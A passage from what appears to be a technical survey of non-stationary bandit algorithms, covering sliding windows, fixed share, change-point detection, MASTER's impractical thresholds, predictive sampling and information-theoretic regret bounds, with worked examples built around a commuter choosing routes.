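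Bandit-over-bandit hedges over window lengths as well as arms, since Exp3 keeps assigning some blocks to windows that have done badly. But its guarantee is relative to the best single window for the whole horizon. If the environment changes rapidly for decades and then slowly for decades, that window may suit neither period.

### A flaw in the proofs for linear rewards

Cheung and colleagues first presented the method for linear bandits, where trying one arm also gives information about others. Each arm has d known features, such as a route's length and its number of traffic lights. Its expected reward is the sum of these features, each multiplied by an unknown coefficient that can change over time. The agent estimates the coefficients by least squares from the last w steps.

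With separate arms, the effect of stale data is easy to bound. An average of past means lies within their range, so it differs from the current mean by at most the total change within the window. The conference version of the work, *Learning to Optimize under Non-Stationarity* (2019), claims the same bound for least squares. *Efficient Learning in Non-Stationary Linear Markov Decision Processes* (2020), by Touati and Vincent, describes errors in the proof.

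In the linear case, a matrix replaces the weights in the average. The proof uses bounds of 0 and 1 on the eigenvalues of this matrix to show that it cannot lengthen a vector. That inference is valid for symmetric matrices, but this matrix need not be symmetric. For example, the matrix with rows (0.5, 10) and (0, 0.25) has eigenvalues 0.5 and 0.25, yet it turns the vector (0, 1) into (10, 0.25). A small change in one coefficient may therefore cause a large error in the estimate of another.

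Touati and Vincent's corrected bound multiplies the error from stale data by a factor that grows like √w, so the best window is shorter. In terms of T and V alone, its length falls from (T/V)^(2/3) to (T/V)^(1/2), and the regret bound rises from V^(1/3)T^(2/3) to V^(1/4)T^(3/4). For T = 10^6 and V = 10, the window falls from about 2,200 steps to about 320, and the regret bound rises from about 21,500 to 56,000.

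The same error appeared in other work. Russac, Vernade and Cappé (2019) claimed the T^(2/3) rate for a discounted algorithm in *Weighted Linear Bandits for Non-Stationary Environments*, and Zhao and co-authors claimed it for periodic restarts. The revised version of the restart paper, *A Simple Approach for Non-stationary Linear Bandits* (2021), also corrects the analysis and shows that restarts have the same guarantee as windows and discounting. Touati and Vincent credit Peng Zhao with noticing the error first.

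Cheung and colleagues acknowledged the mistake and added the assumption that the arms' feature vectors are orthogonal. This always holds in an ordinary bandit because each arm has its own feature, so the mistake doesn't affect the 4,600-step window for ten separate arms.

Touati and Vincent left open whether forgetting old data can reach the T^(2/3) rate in linear bandits, and a flawed upper bound does not show that it performs badly. They report that Wei and Luo reached that rate in 2021 with a different method, which runs copies of a stationary algorithm for different lengths of time to detect changes. *Revisiting Weighted Strategy for Non-stationary Parametric Bandits and MDPs* (Wang, Zhao and Zhou, 2026) simplified the discounted algorithm for linear bandits without changing its regret bound.

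### Keeping some weight on every option

Herbster and Warmuth's fixed share method, from 1998, keeps one weight per option and no other record of the past. It applies to a forecaster who follows one of several experts on each round and afterwards sees how well all of them did. After each round the forecaster makes two updates:

1. It multiplies each expert's weight by e^(−η × loss), where η is the learning rate, and rescales the weights so that they add up to 1.
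2. It takes a share α of every expert's weight and divides it equally among the other experts.

Suppose there are two experts, with a learning rate of 0.5 and a share of 0.01. For 100 rounds expert A has a loss of 0 and expert B a loss of 1, and then the losses swap. Without sharing, B's weight after the first 100 rounds is e^(−50), or about 2 × 10⁻²², times A's. Each round after the swap multiplies this ratio by e^(0.5), or about 1.65, so B needs another 100 rounds to match A's weight. With sharing, B's weight can never fall below 0.01, and from there the same growth brings it to one half in about 9 rounds. In this example B needs only 7 rounds, because the regular transfers from A keep its weight at about 0.025 before the swap.

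The sharing step is also what Bayes' rule requires if the best expert changes at random. Suppose one of n experts is the right one to follow on each round, and before the next round a different expert, chosen at random, takes its place with probability α. Let P(i) be the forecaster's probability that expert i was right on the current round, given everything seen so far. The probability that expert i will be right on the next round is then

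(1 − α) P(i) + α (1 − P(i)) / (n − 1),

which is exactly the sharing step. The other step is Bayes' rule for new evidence, with e^(−η × loss) as the likelihood. A share of 0.01 thus amounts to the belief that the best expert changes once every 100 rounds on average. The railway crossing with memory follows the same law. With q = 0.02, a fresh toss decides its state on 2 percent of mornings and reverses it half of those times, so it switches between open and blocked with probability 0.01.

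Fixed share can serve either tracking or hedging, depending on how the forecaster uses the weights. A Bayesian who believes this model and wants the lowest expected loss on the next round follows the expert with the most weight. This is tracking, and the weights allow for the chance that the better expert has just changed. The forecaster doesn't need to test the other expert, because it sees both results anyway. A forecaster who instead picks experts at random in proportion to their weights follows B on about 2.5 percent of rounds while A is better. This hedging adds about 0.025 to the expected loss per round, but gives some protection if the losses are designed to exploit a predictable forecaster.

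For bandits, where the agent sees only the reward of the arm it picks, Auer and colleagues combined the sharing step with Exp3 to create Exp3.S. The algorithm divides the reward by the probability of having picked that arm, raises the arm's weight accordingly, and then gives every arm a small part of the total weight. It also picks an arm uniformly at random on a fixed fraction of steps. Sharing lets a rarely picked arm's weight recover quickly once its rewards improve, and the random picks ensure that the agent detects the improvement.

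For ten arms, a million steps and ten changes, the settings that Garivier and Moulines quote from Auer and colleagues make about 3 percent of the picks uniformly random, or 31,000 in total. The regret bound is about 106,000 with all constants included. The agent makes these random picks as an explicit hedge, at the same rate however sure it is of the best arm. An agent that uses a margin of uncertainty instead directs its tests to the arms it knows least about.

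In simulations, the less targeted exploration of Exp3.S hurt its performance. Garivier and Moulines found that it took longer than windowed or discounted UCB to respond to abrupt changes, and had higher regret when one arm's success rate followed a smooth wave. In a test by Cheung and colleagues with two arms following opposite waves, sliding-window UCB had about 20 percent of the regret of a version of Exp3.S. None of these tests used rewards chosen by an adversary, which the guarantee for Exp3.S also covers.

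## Detecting changes and restarting

Sliding windows and discounting forget old data at a constant rate, even when nothing changes. A commuter who uses a window of 1,000 mornings keeps discarding good data about her routes even if there are no roadworks for decades. She could instead keep all her data, choose routes as if their success rates were fixed, and run a statistical test for change as new results come in. When the test raises an alarm, she discards the old data and starts learning again. Between alarms she is tracking, except when she chooses a route to collect data for the test.

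### A change-point test, step by step

*Efficient Change-Point Detection for Tackling Piecewise-Stationary Bandits* (Besson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2019) combines klUCB, a refinement of UCB1, with the generalized likelihood ratio test. The resulting algorithm, GLR-klUCB, uses the rewards from an arm since the last restart to test whether their mean has stayed the same or changed once at an unknown point.

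Suppose the commuter has driven the river road 175 times since her last restart. She arrived on time on 40 of the first 100 trips and on 60 of the next 75. The test has five steps:

1. Split the record at some trip, here after the hundredth, and compute the success rate before the split (0.4), after it (0.8) and overall (0.571).
2. Measure how badly the overall rate fits each part, using kl(x, y) = x ln(x/y) + (1 − x) ln((1 − x)/(1 − y)). This is zero if the observed rate x equals the assumed rate y, and it grows as they move apart. Here the two values are 0.059 and 0.117.
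3. Multiply each value by the number of trips in its part and add the results, which gives 14.68.
4. Repeat this for every possible split and keep the largest total.
5. Give an alarm if that total is at least ln(n^1.5/δ), where n is the number of trips and δ is the accepted risk of a false alarm. For n = 175 and δ = 0.001 the threshold is 14.65, so the commuter restarts.

Five trips earlier, with 56 successes in 70 recent trips, the same split would have given 14.1, below the threshold. Smaller changes take much longer to detect because the number of trips needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the change's size.

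Besson and colleagues prove that a somewhat higher threshold keeps the chance of ever giving a false alarm to at most δ, but they recommend the simpler threshold in practice. The likelihood ratio test tries every split of the data and estimates the mean on each side, so unlike the earlier algorithms CUSUM-UCB and M-UCB, it doesn't require the user to specify the smallest change worth detecting.

When the detector signals a change on one arm, the agent can discard its data on every arm or only on that one. Discarding everything wastes good data if only one arm has changed, but Besson and colleagues obtain slightly stronger guarantees for this version. Both versions did well in their simulations.

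### What forced tests cost

The GLR test can detect changes only in arms that the agent pulls, and klUCB, like UCB1, soon pulls inferior-looking arms only rarely. Because of the lower bound of Garivier and Moulines, GLR-klUCB reserves a fraction of steps for pulling each arm in turn, regardless of its past rewards.

A larger share costs more while nothing changes but shortens the delay before an alarm. Suppose there are ten arms and a million steps, one neglected arm becomes the best, and the alarm takes 75 forced pulls of that arm. If each forced pull and each step of delay costs 0.2, the losses are roughly:

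| Share of steps forced | Loss from forced pulls | Steps until the alarm | Loss from the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 200 | 750,000 | 150,000 |
| 1% | 2,000 | 75,000 | 15,000 |
| 2.7% | 5,400 | 28,000 | 5,600 |
| 10% | 20,000 | 7,500 | 1,500 |

For a single change, the total is smallest at a share of about 2.7 percent. With more changes, the loss from delay occurs once per change, so the best share grows with the square root of the number of changes. An agent that does not know this number can estimate it by counting its own alarms. In GLR-klUCB, the share is proportional to √(kK ln T / T), where k is one more than the number of restarts so far. With a proportionality constant of 1, ten arms and a million steps, the share starts at 1.2 percent and reaches 3.7 percent after nine restarts. The agent then pulls each arm at least once every 270 steps, compared with every 850 at the start.

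With this schedule, GLR-klUCB achieves the usual square-root rate in the number of changes, but only if the changes are large and far apart. Ignoring constants, consecutive changes of size c must be more than about √(KT ln T)/c² steps apart. In the running example, that is 73,000 steps for changes of 0.4 and 1.2 million for changes of 0.1, which is longer than the horizon. The guarantee therefore does not cover small changes, although the algorithm performed well in simulations outside these conditions.

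AdSwitch, which Auer, Gajane and Ortner published in 2019, reaches the square-root rate without knowing the number of changes and without a penalty for small ones. As Besson and colleagues describe it, the algorithm drops clearly inferior arms and then tests them in bursts. It randomly picks a size of change to look for, with probability proportional to the size, and pulls the arm about 1/size² times in a row. Ignoring constants, a burst that looks for a change of 0.4 takes about 6 pulls, and one for a change of 0.1 takes 100. The shorter bursts are four times as frequent, which makes sense because large changes add more regret per step and take fewer pulls to detect.

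Despite its guarantee, AdSwitch is not very practical. Its computing time grows with the fourth power of the horizon, while that of GLR-klUCB grows with the square. In simulations over short horizons, GLR-klUCB greatly outperformed a simplified version of AdSwitch.

### Changes that need no restart

A change in an arm's mean does not always change which arm the agent should choose. If rain slows every route equally, GLR-klUCB may restart even though the best route has not changed. In 2022, Suk and Kpotufe proposed a narrower criterion, which Suk later applied to smooth changes. An arm has *significant regret* over an interval of n steps if its shortfall from the best arm at each step totals at least √(Kn). A *significant shift* occurs once every arm has had significant regret over some interval since the last such shift.

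A good learner would lose about √(Kn) over n steps even if the environment never changed, so a shortfall below this threshold is no worse than the normal loss from learning. Suppose the highway is always 0.02 worse than the better of the commuter's other two routes. Its shortfall becomes significant only when 0.02n reaches √(3n), which takes 7,500 mornings. Until then there can be no significant shift, even if which of the other two routes is better changes every day.

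Nguyen, Gaucher and Vernade (2025), in *Non-Stationary Lipschitz Bandits*, point out that significant shifts never outnumber changes of the best arm, which never outnumber changes of any kind. They extend the notion of significant shifts to a continuous range of arms, such as all prices between 0 and 1. The agent must then also decide how finely to divide the range when it looks for changes. With a finer grid, it can locate changes more precisely but must explore more.

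Suk and Kpotufe's algorithm, META, needs no information about the changes. Up to logarithmic factors, its regret is at most the sum of √(K × length) over the periods between significant shifts. It picks at random among the remaining arms and drops an arm when its estimated shortfall becomes significant. At random times it also starts *replays*, which bring back all the arms for a limited period. The chance of starting a replay of length m is proportional to 1/√(m × steps since the last restart). Over a million steps without a restart, this gives about 62 replays of 1,024 steps and 8 of 65,536. The shorter ones are for detecting average shortfalls of about 0.03 per step, and the longer ones for detecting shortfalls of about 0.004. META restarts only when every arm has been dropped at some point since the last restart.

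The replays are unnecessary if one arm stays safe, meaning it never has significant regret. Suk proves that the agent can then drop arms for good. Its regret is at most of the order of ln T divided by the gap, summed over the inferior arms and over the stretches between changes. An agent that knew every change point and restarted at each one would have the same rate. With nine arms 0.2 below the best, this comes to about 620 per stretch, while √(KT) is about 3,200. The regret can be far lower still, because changes that don't alter the gaps add nothing to it.

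This result does not contradict Garivier and Moulines, whose lower bound relies on a neglected arm rising far above the others. Playing the old leader after that rise incurs large regret, as does playing the new leader before it, so neither arm is safe throughout. In practice, an agent rarely knows in advance that some arm will stay safe. Limits on smoothness guarantee a safe arm only if all the gaps and their rates of change over the horizon stay below √(K/T), or about 0.003 in the running example. An agent that permanently drops arms can incur regret on nearly every remaining step if it is wrong, and META's replays protect against that.

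### MASTER

*Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge* (Wei and Luo, 2021) presents MASTER, an algorithm designed to work with almost any learner built for a stationary environment. MASTER runs copies of the learner for different lengths of time. The learner must supply an optimistic estimate of the best achievable reward, which UCB methods already compute, and must have low regret while the environment changes very little.

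MASTER divides time into blocks. In each block, it schedules one copy of the learner for the whole block and adds shorter copies at random. If the learner's average regret falls like 1/√t, a block of 1,024 steps contains on average two copies of 256 steps and eight of 16 steps. At each step, the shortest copy scheduled then chooses the action and learns from the result, while the others pause. Short copies can detect large changes quickly, and long ones have enough data to detect small changes.

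MASTER restarts when either of two tests detects a change. The first compares the average reward during a copy's run with the lowest optimistic estimate so far in the block. If the average is much higher, some option must have improved. The second checks whether the rewards over the whole block fall too far short of the estimates. Wei and Luo claimed that this gives the best possible rates, both in the number of changes and in the total variation, without knowledge of either. They applied the result to ordinary and linear bandits and to several kinds of decision process, but ran no experiments.

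### Tests that do not fire

Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2024), in *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?*, showed that the thresholds of these tests are too high for practical use. The test for improvement fires when the difference between an average reward and an estimate is at least

54 (log₂ T + 1) ln(T/δ) ρ(m),

where m is the length of the copy's run and ρ(m), the bound on the learner's average regret, is at least 1/√m. Rewards and estimates lie between 0 and 1, so the difference can never exceed 1. With a horizon of a million steps, the threshold is at least 15.6, even for a copy that runs the whole time.

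From this, Gerogiannis and colleagues conclude that MASTER's tests can fire only if the horizon is at least 1.24 billion steps. That figure comes from the test for improvement. The other test's threshold is a third as high, and by the same arithmetic it would need a horizon of only about 80 million steps in the most favorable case. For a two-armed bandit with the settings that Wei and Luo propose, the minimum rises to 143 billion steps.

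The regret bound has a similar problem. With its constants and logarithms included, it is at least 1.4 billion for a horizon of a million steps, although no policy's regret can exceed a million. The bound stays above the trivial limit, which is the number of steps, until the horizon reaches about 4 × 10^14 steps.

Simulations with five arms and up to 100,000 steps agreed with the analysis. In 4,000 runs of each problem at the longest horizon, MASTER declared no changes. It performed about as well as a version of klUCB that restarts at random on 5 percent of steps. GLR-klUCB usually did much better, but the number of changes it declared depended on their size. It declared 8.3 on average when ten changes each moved a random set of arms by 0.1 to 0.4, but 1.2 when each change made the worst arm the best by at most 0.05.

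Versions of GLR-klUCB without forced tests often had the lowest regret, probably because the random changes affected three of the five arms on average. The arm in use was often among them, so the agent could detect many changes from its normal choices. These simulations therefore do not show that forced tests are unnecessary when a single neglected arm improves.

In *DARLING*, Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2026) also report an error in the proof of MASTER's regret bound. Wei and Luo need the probability that MASTER schedules a copy given that a certain event has occurred, but they use the unconditional probability, which is different. Gerogiannis and colleagues see no way to repair the argument. The bound is therefore unproven, though MASTER might still satisfy it.

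Touati and Vincent cited MASTER as evidence that linear bandits allow a T^(2/3) rate. According to Wei and Luo, Cheung and colleagues also reached this rate for a known variation budget, using algorithms for adversarial rewards, so in that case the conclusion does not depend on MASTER.

### Newer detectors

The same research group has developed a rival to MASTER, so it has a stake in how MASTER performs in its simulations. Anyone can check the arithmetic of the thresholds, however. *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments* presents the group's bandit method, DAL, which generalizes the design of GLR-klUCB by combining any learner for stationary bandits with any suitable change-point test and a schedule of forced pulls. *A Modularized Framework for Piecewise-Stationary Restless Bandits* (2026) applies a similar design to restless bandits.

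When arms are related, DAL can detect changes by testing only some of them. In a linear bandit with 100 arms and ten features, ten well-chosen arms are enough, because any change in the coefficients alters the mean of at least one of them. If the agent picks three of twelve items each round and sees how each performs, it can test all twelve in four rounds. DAL's guarantee still requires changes to be large enough to detect and far enough apart.

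In 50,000-step experiments on nine kinds of bandit, DAL generally had lower regret than its competitors, including some that knew how much change to expect. Forced pulls seem to have contributed little to some of these results. In the linear bandit with about nine changes, the published formula, with natural logarithms, puts more than 50,000 steps between rounds of forced pulls, so the agent would make ten forced pulls after each restart and no more until the next restart. DAL could still detect changes because the test in these experiments also used the rewards from the learner's own choices.

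DAL also handled slow drift well, restarting once the accumulated change was large enough to detect. In a bandit with yes-or-no rewards, a discounting method given the true variation had 3.4 times DAL's regret at the slowest drift tested. Discounting did better when the drift was fast, because the learner's estimates went out of date before the test could reliably detect the change.

A separate experiment compared two ways of choosing which arms to test when the change test used only the rewards from forced pulls. One tested the arms in turn. The other also tested every arm regularly, but gave extra pulls to arms that already showed some evidence of change. Over a million steps, the second method cut the average delay before an alarm from 7,482 to 3,288 steps and reduced regret by 13 percent. Over 50,000 steps, it made almost no difference to regret.

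### Paying for information

Forced exploration is unnecessary when the agent can detect every change that matters through its normal choices. Mukherjee and Maillard studied bandits in which all arms change at once, so the agent can detect a change from the rewards of the arm it is using. Seznec et al. studied arms whose rewards can only fall, so an unused arm cannot improve. In both cases, the algorithms can achieve logarithmic regret on some problems without forced exploration.

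*Logarithmic Regret via Passive Change Detection in Piecewise-Stationary Self-Tuning Regulation* (2026) has a similar result for a controller that keeps a system's output on target. An ideal controller leaves only random noise in the output, so more variation than that is a sign that the system has changed. The controller can detect this extra variation during normal operation.

In a general bandit, the only purpose of forced tests is to gather information about change. If a traffic bulletin gave the current success rate of every route each morning, the commuter could stop her test trips and lose nothing. She might still take the train once a month to keep her parking permit, which she would otherwise lose. The methods in this section never act just to keep an option available. In their setting they do not need to, because AdSwitch and META can bring back a dropped arm at any time, with no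 loss beyond the steps spent testing it. After an alarm, the agent goes back to tracking and learns which arm is now best as if the new conditions would last.

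## How much to explore when information goes stale

The methods described so far assume little about how rewards will change, and most of their guarantees are for the worst case. Suppose instead that the agent knows how often each arm's rewards change and how likely each new value is, but can see an arm's current state only by choosing that arm. In principle, it can then calculate the expected reward of every policy, and therefore exactly how much reward a test is worth.

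### One safe arm and one risky arm

Suppose the commuter has two routes. The highway is the safe arm. She arrives on time there with a probability s that never changes. The back streets are the risky arm, and they lead over the railway crossing with memory. Each night, with probability q, a fresh coin toss decides the state of the crossing. She arrives on time (reward 1) if it is open and late (reward 0) if it is blocked. She knows s and q, but she can learn the state of the crossing only by driving there.

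Since half of the fresh tosses change nothing, an open crossing stays open for 2/q mornings on average. Suppose she has stayed away so long that the odds are even. In a trial, she drives to the crossing and, if it is open, keeps using it until she finds it blocked. With probability ½ she fails on the first morning and the trial is over. With probability ½ she has 2/q successes on average before the failure that ends the trial. A trial therefore earns ½ × 2/q = 1/q on average, and because every trial includes exactly one failure, it takes 1 + 1/q mornings. Her average reward during a trial is

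(1/q) / (1 + 1/q) = 1/(1 + q) per morning.

If she wants the highest long-run average reward, a trial pays only if s is below 1/(1 + q).

A commuter who cared about just the next morning would try the back streets only if s were below ½. The difference between the two thresholds, 1/(1 + q) − ½, reflects the value of information. It is close to ½ when the crossing rarely changes, about 0.41 at q = 0.1, and 0.17 at q = 0.5. It is zero at q = 1 because today's state doesn't help predict tomorrow's.

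After a failure the odds are worse than even. The chance that the crossing is open n mornings later is (1 − (1 − q)ⁿ)/2, which climbs back toward ½ while she stays away. A long wait gives her better odds, but a short one lets her catch an opening sooner. With s = 0.8, the policies with the highest long-run average are:

| Chance of a fresh toss (q) | Highway mornings between trials | Chance the crossing is open when she tries | Trials per 1,000 mornings | Average reward |
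|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 127 | 6% | 4 | 0.894 |
| 0.01 | 41 | 17% | 13 | 0.880 |
| 0.05 | 19 | 32% | 30 | 0.854 |
| 0.1 | 14 | 40% | 44 | 0.834 |
| 0.2 | 14 | 48% | 50 | 0.808 |
| 0.25 or more | no trials | – | 0 | 0.800 |

The amount of testing rises with the speed of change and then falls to zero. If the crossing never changes, she needs only one trial. With moderate change, she has to repeat the trials, more often as change speeds up. Once q reaches 0.25, trials are no longer worthwhile and she stays on the highway permanently.

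She also gives up less with each test as change speeds up. At q = 0.001 she passes up a highway trip with an 80 percent chance of success to try the crossing at a 6 percent chance, because an open crossing would stay open for 2,000 mornings on average. At q = 0.2 it would stay open for only ten, so she waits until the odds of finding it open are nearly even.

Impatience has the same effect as fast change. Suppose she discounts later rewards by a factor γ per morning, and let x be her discounted gain over the highway from starting at a crossing that is open today. A trial from even odds breaks even if x/2 = s/2, since a blocked crossing costs her s. At that point

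x = (1 − s) + γ[(1 − q/2)x − (q/2)s],

and setting x = s gives the threshold

s = 1/(2 − γ(1 − q)).

The threshold depends on the discount factor and the chance that the crossing keeps its state only through their product. A commuter who discounts by 10 percent per morning, at a crossing that never changes, has the same threshold, 0.91, as a commuter who does not discount but faces a 10 percent chance of a fresh toss each morning. The threshold is also a property of the risky arm alone, which is the idea behind index policies for problems with many arms.

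### Thompson sampling and short-lived information

Exact calculation becomes impractical with many arms, so agents need simpler rules. In the paper that introduced predictive sampling, Liu and colleagues use a problem much like the commuter's to show how badly Thompson sampling can perform, even with a correct model of how rewards change.

An agent tosses one of two coins at each step and receives a dollar for heads. The first coin lands heads with probability 0.99. The second is either two-headed or two-tailed, with equal chance, and at each step a fresh coin of this kind replaces it with probability 0.99. In the commuter's terms, s and q are both 0.99. Since s is above the threshold 1/(1 + q), which is about 0.50, the best policy never tosses the second coin and earns an average of 99 cents per step.

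Under Thompson sampling, the agent draws a success rate for each coin from its current beliefs. The draw for the second coin is 1 about half of the time, which beats 0.99, so the agent tosses that coin on about half of the steps. Those tosses earn about 50 cents on average, so the overall average is at most 75 cents. Each toss reveals which kind of coin the second one is, but the coin is almost always replaced before the agent can use this information.

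More coins make the problem worse. If there are 500 risky coins and only 1 percent of the replacements always land heads, at least one draw equals 1 on more than 99 percent of steps. On those steps, the agent tosses a coin that almost certainly lands tails. Liu and colleagues show that with enough coins, Thompson sampling earns at most 2 cents per step, while the first coin still pays 99 cents. By adjusting the numbers, they can bring Thompson sampling's average reward as close to zero as they like while another policy earns almost a dollar.

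Sliding windows and discounting would not solve this, because they improve the agent's estimates of the current success rates, and in the coin problem its beliefs are already correct. The loss comes from the selection rule, which favors coins the agent is uncertain about, however soon the information from a toss will be out of date.

The rule also depends on how one describes the coin. If a new coin arrives at every step, two descriptions fit equally well, as with the crossing without memory. A Thompson sampler never tosses the coin if it models the success rate as a constant 0.5, but tosses it half the time if it models the rate as jumping between 0 and 1.

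### Predictive sampling

Predictive sampling replaces the draw of current success rates with a draw of future rewards. At each step, the agent

1. draws a complete sequence of future rewards for all arms, starting with the next step, from its beliefs given everything it has seen,
2. calculates the expected reward of each arm now, as if it knew that this future would happen, and
3. picks the arm with the highest expected reward.

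Suppose the commuter uses predictive sampling when the odds on the crossing are even. In half of the futures she draws, the crossing is open tomorrow, which means it is open today with probability 1 − q/2. In the other half, it is blocked tomorrow and open today with probability q/2. So her estimate for the back streets is either 1 − q/2 or q/2, whereas Thompson sampling would draw 1 or 0. When change is slow, the two rules nearly agree. In the coin problem, the two values are 0.505 and 0.495, both far below 0.99, so she would never toss the second coin. In a stationary bandit, predictive sampling is the same policy as Thompson sampling from beliefs about the reward distributions.

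Predictive sampling still only approximates the best policy. With s = 0.8, the commuter should stop running trials once q reaches 0.25, but under predictive sampling she keeps trying the back streets when the odds are even until q reaches 0.4, where 1 − q/2 falls to 0.8. At q = 0.3, even a well-conducted trial loses about 0.13 on average compared with the highway. Thompson sampling does worse, because when the odds are even it tries the back streets half of the time, whatever q is.

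Liu and colleagues also apply predictive sampling to arms whose means drift. Each arm's mean is ρ times its previous value plus a random shock, so information lasts longer when ρ is near 1. Given the same history, predictive sampling and Thompson sampling draw from normal distributions with the same center, but predictive sampling's distribution is narrower. For an untried arm whose mean has a long-run variance of 1 and whose reward noise also has variance 1, their formula gives predictive sampling 56 percent of Thompson sampling's variance at ρ = 0.9, 13 percent at ρ = 0.5 and 0.5 percent at ρ = 0.1. The agent therefore explores an arm more when information about it lasts longer, with no parameter to tune.

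In simulations with two such arms and 1,000 steps, predictive sampling collected more reward than Thompson sampling for every combination of ρ tested. In an example with ρ = 0.1 for one arm and 0.9 for the other, it was also ahead throughout the first 200 steps, so its later success did not require early losses. The comparison is fair because both algorithms were given the law of change. Predictive sampling also beat discounted UCB, sliding-window UCB and the restart policy of Besbes and colleagues, but these rules do not use the full law of change, which may explain some of the advantage.

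The regret bound for predictive sampling rests on a quantity called predictive information. At each step it measures how much the current rewards of all arms would tell an observer about future rewards, beyond what past rewards had already told. Let P be its total over T steps. With K arms and rewards between 0 and 1,

regret ≤ √(½ K T P).

The proof shows that the square of the expected loss at a step is at most K/2 times the information the agent gains about future rewards at that step. A step with a large expected loss must therefore give the agent a lot of information, and the agent can gain at most P in total over the horizon. Regret here is the loss relative to an observer who sees all future rewards but not the current ones. In problems that have the same statistics when run backward, as the crossing does, this regret is at least as large as the loss relative to an observer who has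 seen all past rewards of every arm.

If nothing changes, P stays bounded and regret grows like √T, but if the arms keep changing, P usually grows in proportion to T, and so does the bound. The bound is then useful only if the loss it allows per step is small. For the crossing with a highway that succeeds 90 percent of the time, that loss is about 0.08 per morning at q = 0.9 and shrinks to zero as q approaches 1. At q = 0.5 it is 0.38, more than the 0.2 a commuter would lose by picking a route at random. Liu and colleagues find that in this example the bound proves predictive sampling better than random choice only for q above 0.78, and better than Thompson sampling only above 0.85.

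### How unpredictable the best arm is

Min and Russo (2023), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Nonstationary Bandit Learning*, ask how much reward an agent must lose because its environment changes, even if it knows the law governing the changes. They measure the entropy rate h of the sequence of best arms, which is the average new uncertainty per step about which arm is best, given which arms were best before. The rate is zero if one arm stays best forever, or if two arms take turns being best on a fixed schedule.

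For Thompson sampling with K separate arms and rewards between 0 and 1, the long-run regret per step is at most

√(½ K h),

with h in natural units (nats). The argument resembles the one for predictive sampling, with information about the current best arm in place of information about future rewards. Suppose there are ten arms and, on average once every 100,000 steps, a randomly chosen new arm becomes the best. Then h is about 0.00015, and the bound is about 0.027 per step, or 27,000 over a million steps. Up to logarithmic factors, this matches the √(SKT) rate for S stretches between changes, but S now counts only changes of the best arm.

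Changes that affect all arms equally therefore do no harm. Min and Russo illustrate this with A/B tests, in which a company compares two versions of a product while outside events affect both groups of users. They simulate two arms that share a component fluctuating on a time scale of 10 periods, and each arm also has its own component fluctuating on a scale of 50. Each arm's reward is erratic, but in their example the best arm changes only five times in 1,000 periods. Over 1,000 runs for each setting, the regret of Thompson sampling and its windowed versions depended on the slower, separate fluctuations and hardly at all on the shared ones. A similar analysis gives the V^(1/3)T^(2/3) rate of Besbes and colleagues with a variation budget that ignores shared changes.

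For a family of problems, Min and Russo also prove a lower bound on regret in terms of the entropy rate. In other problems, the entropy rate can greatly overstate how much an agent loses when the best arm changes, because it measures how unpredictable the changes are and doesn't reflect their effect on reward. In the two-coin problem, which coin is better is almost a fresh 50-50 draw at each step, so h is close to its maximum of 0.69 and the upper bound on regret is 0.83 per step. Yet an agent that always tosses the first coin loses only half a cent per step compared with perfect foresight, because the second coin, when it is better, is better by just one cent.

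Min and Russo have two remedies for this. The first is to compare the agent with a less ambitious sequence of arms, which they call satisficing. The sequence "always the first coin" has an entropy rate of zero and gives up half a cent per step. The second is to imagine an informant who sees the true state of every arm and sends the agent messages. The bound then replaces the entropy rate with the number of bits per step the informant must send to bring the agent's loss down to a given level. In the coin problem, the agent can keep its loss to half a cent without any messages. Both remedies support the same advice as the commuter's table, that when change is too fast to follow, the agent should settle for an arm that is good on average.

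### Seeking information about future best arms

The usual measure of progress in Thompson sampling is information about the current best arm, which is a natural choice when the best arm never changes. Information-directed sampling, an earlier method by Russo and Van Roy, explicitly weighs expected loss against this information. *Future Information-Directed Sampling for Bayesian Nonstationary Bandits* (Song, Russo and Pacchiano, 2026) instead uses information about the best arms of all later steps.

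Their algorithm, FIDS, chooses a probability π(a) for each arm a so as to maximize

Σ π(a) E[R(a)] + σ √(2K Σ π(a) I(a)).

Here E[R(a)] is the expected reward of arm a now, and I(a) is the information its reward would give about the sequence of best arms from the next step to the end. The constant σ limits how far rewards differ from their expected value, and is ½ for rewards between 0 and 1. At each step, some mixture of at most two arms achieves the maximum, so the agent can find such a mixture by comparing pairs of arms.

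A memoryless example shows how much the change of target can improve reward. In each round, a fair coin toss sets the success rates of two arms to either 0.4 and 0.2 or 0.3 and 0.4. The first arm succeeds 35 percent of the time on average and the second 30 percent. The tosses are independent, so no observation helps in later rounds. FIDS therefore always picks the first arm and earns 0.35 per round. Thompson sampling picks each arm half of the time, since each is the best arm in half of the rounds, and earns 0.325. Information-directed sampling picks the second arm about 41 percent of the time, because pulling it gives more information about which arm is currently best, and earns 0.329.

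In the second example, the reward from a poor arm reveals which arm will be best later. There are six arms and 100 rounds, and the rewards change after round 50. In the first half, one of the first five arms has a mean reward of 0.9 and the other four have a mean reward of 0.4. Arm 6 gives k/7, where k is the number of the arm that will be best in the second half. This is never more than 0.86, so arm 6 is never the best arm in the first half. In the second half, arm k gives 3 per round and all the others give 0.5.

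FIDS nevertheless pulls arm 6 in the first half. This makes it slower to find the best of the first five arms, but it has almost no regret after the change. A pull of arm 6 earns about 0.4 less on average than a pull of the best arm, and the reward noise is small enough that a few pulls identify k. An agent that reaches the second half without knowing k and tries the arms in random order picks 2.5 wrong arms on average before the right one, and each wrong pull adds 2.5 to its regret. Thompson sampling and information-directed sampling do not seek out arm 6, because pulling it gives no information about the current best arm. Predictive sampling would also ignore it for most of the first half, because it picks only arms that come out best in some future it has sampled, and in nearly all of those futures another arm yields 0.9.

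The commuter might be in this position if a slow road ran past the council's depot, where she could see which road the crews were about to dig up. Taking the slow road would be the clearest case of hedging, because she already knows it is slower.

The worst-case guarantee of FIDS is twice the bound for Thompson sampling, so the argument for using it depends on examples like these, which Song and colleagues designed to contain useful information about the future. FIDS does less well on the railway crossing problem. With s = 0.8 and q = 0.5, the best policy never tries the back streets, and neither does predictive sampling. When the crossing is equally likely to be open or closed, FIDS tries them with a probability of about 0.36, although a trip there loses 0.3 on average and its result cannot help the commuter later, since even an open crossing has only a 0.75 probability of being open the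 next morning. This happens because the square root in the FIDS formula rises very steeply from zero. If the arm with the highest expected reward provides no information about the future, FIDS gives some probability to an arm that does, however little it provides. In the commuter's problem, FIDS would stop testing the back streets completely only at q = 1.

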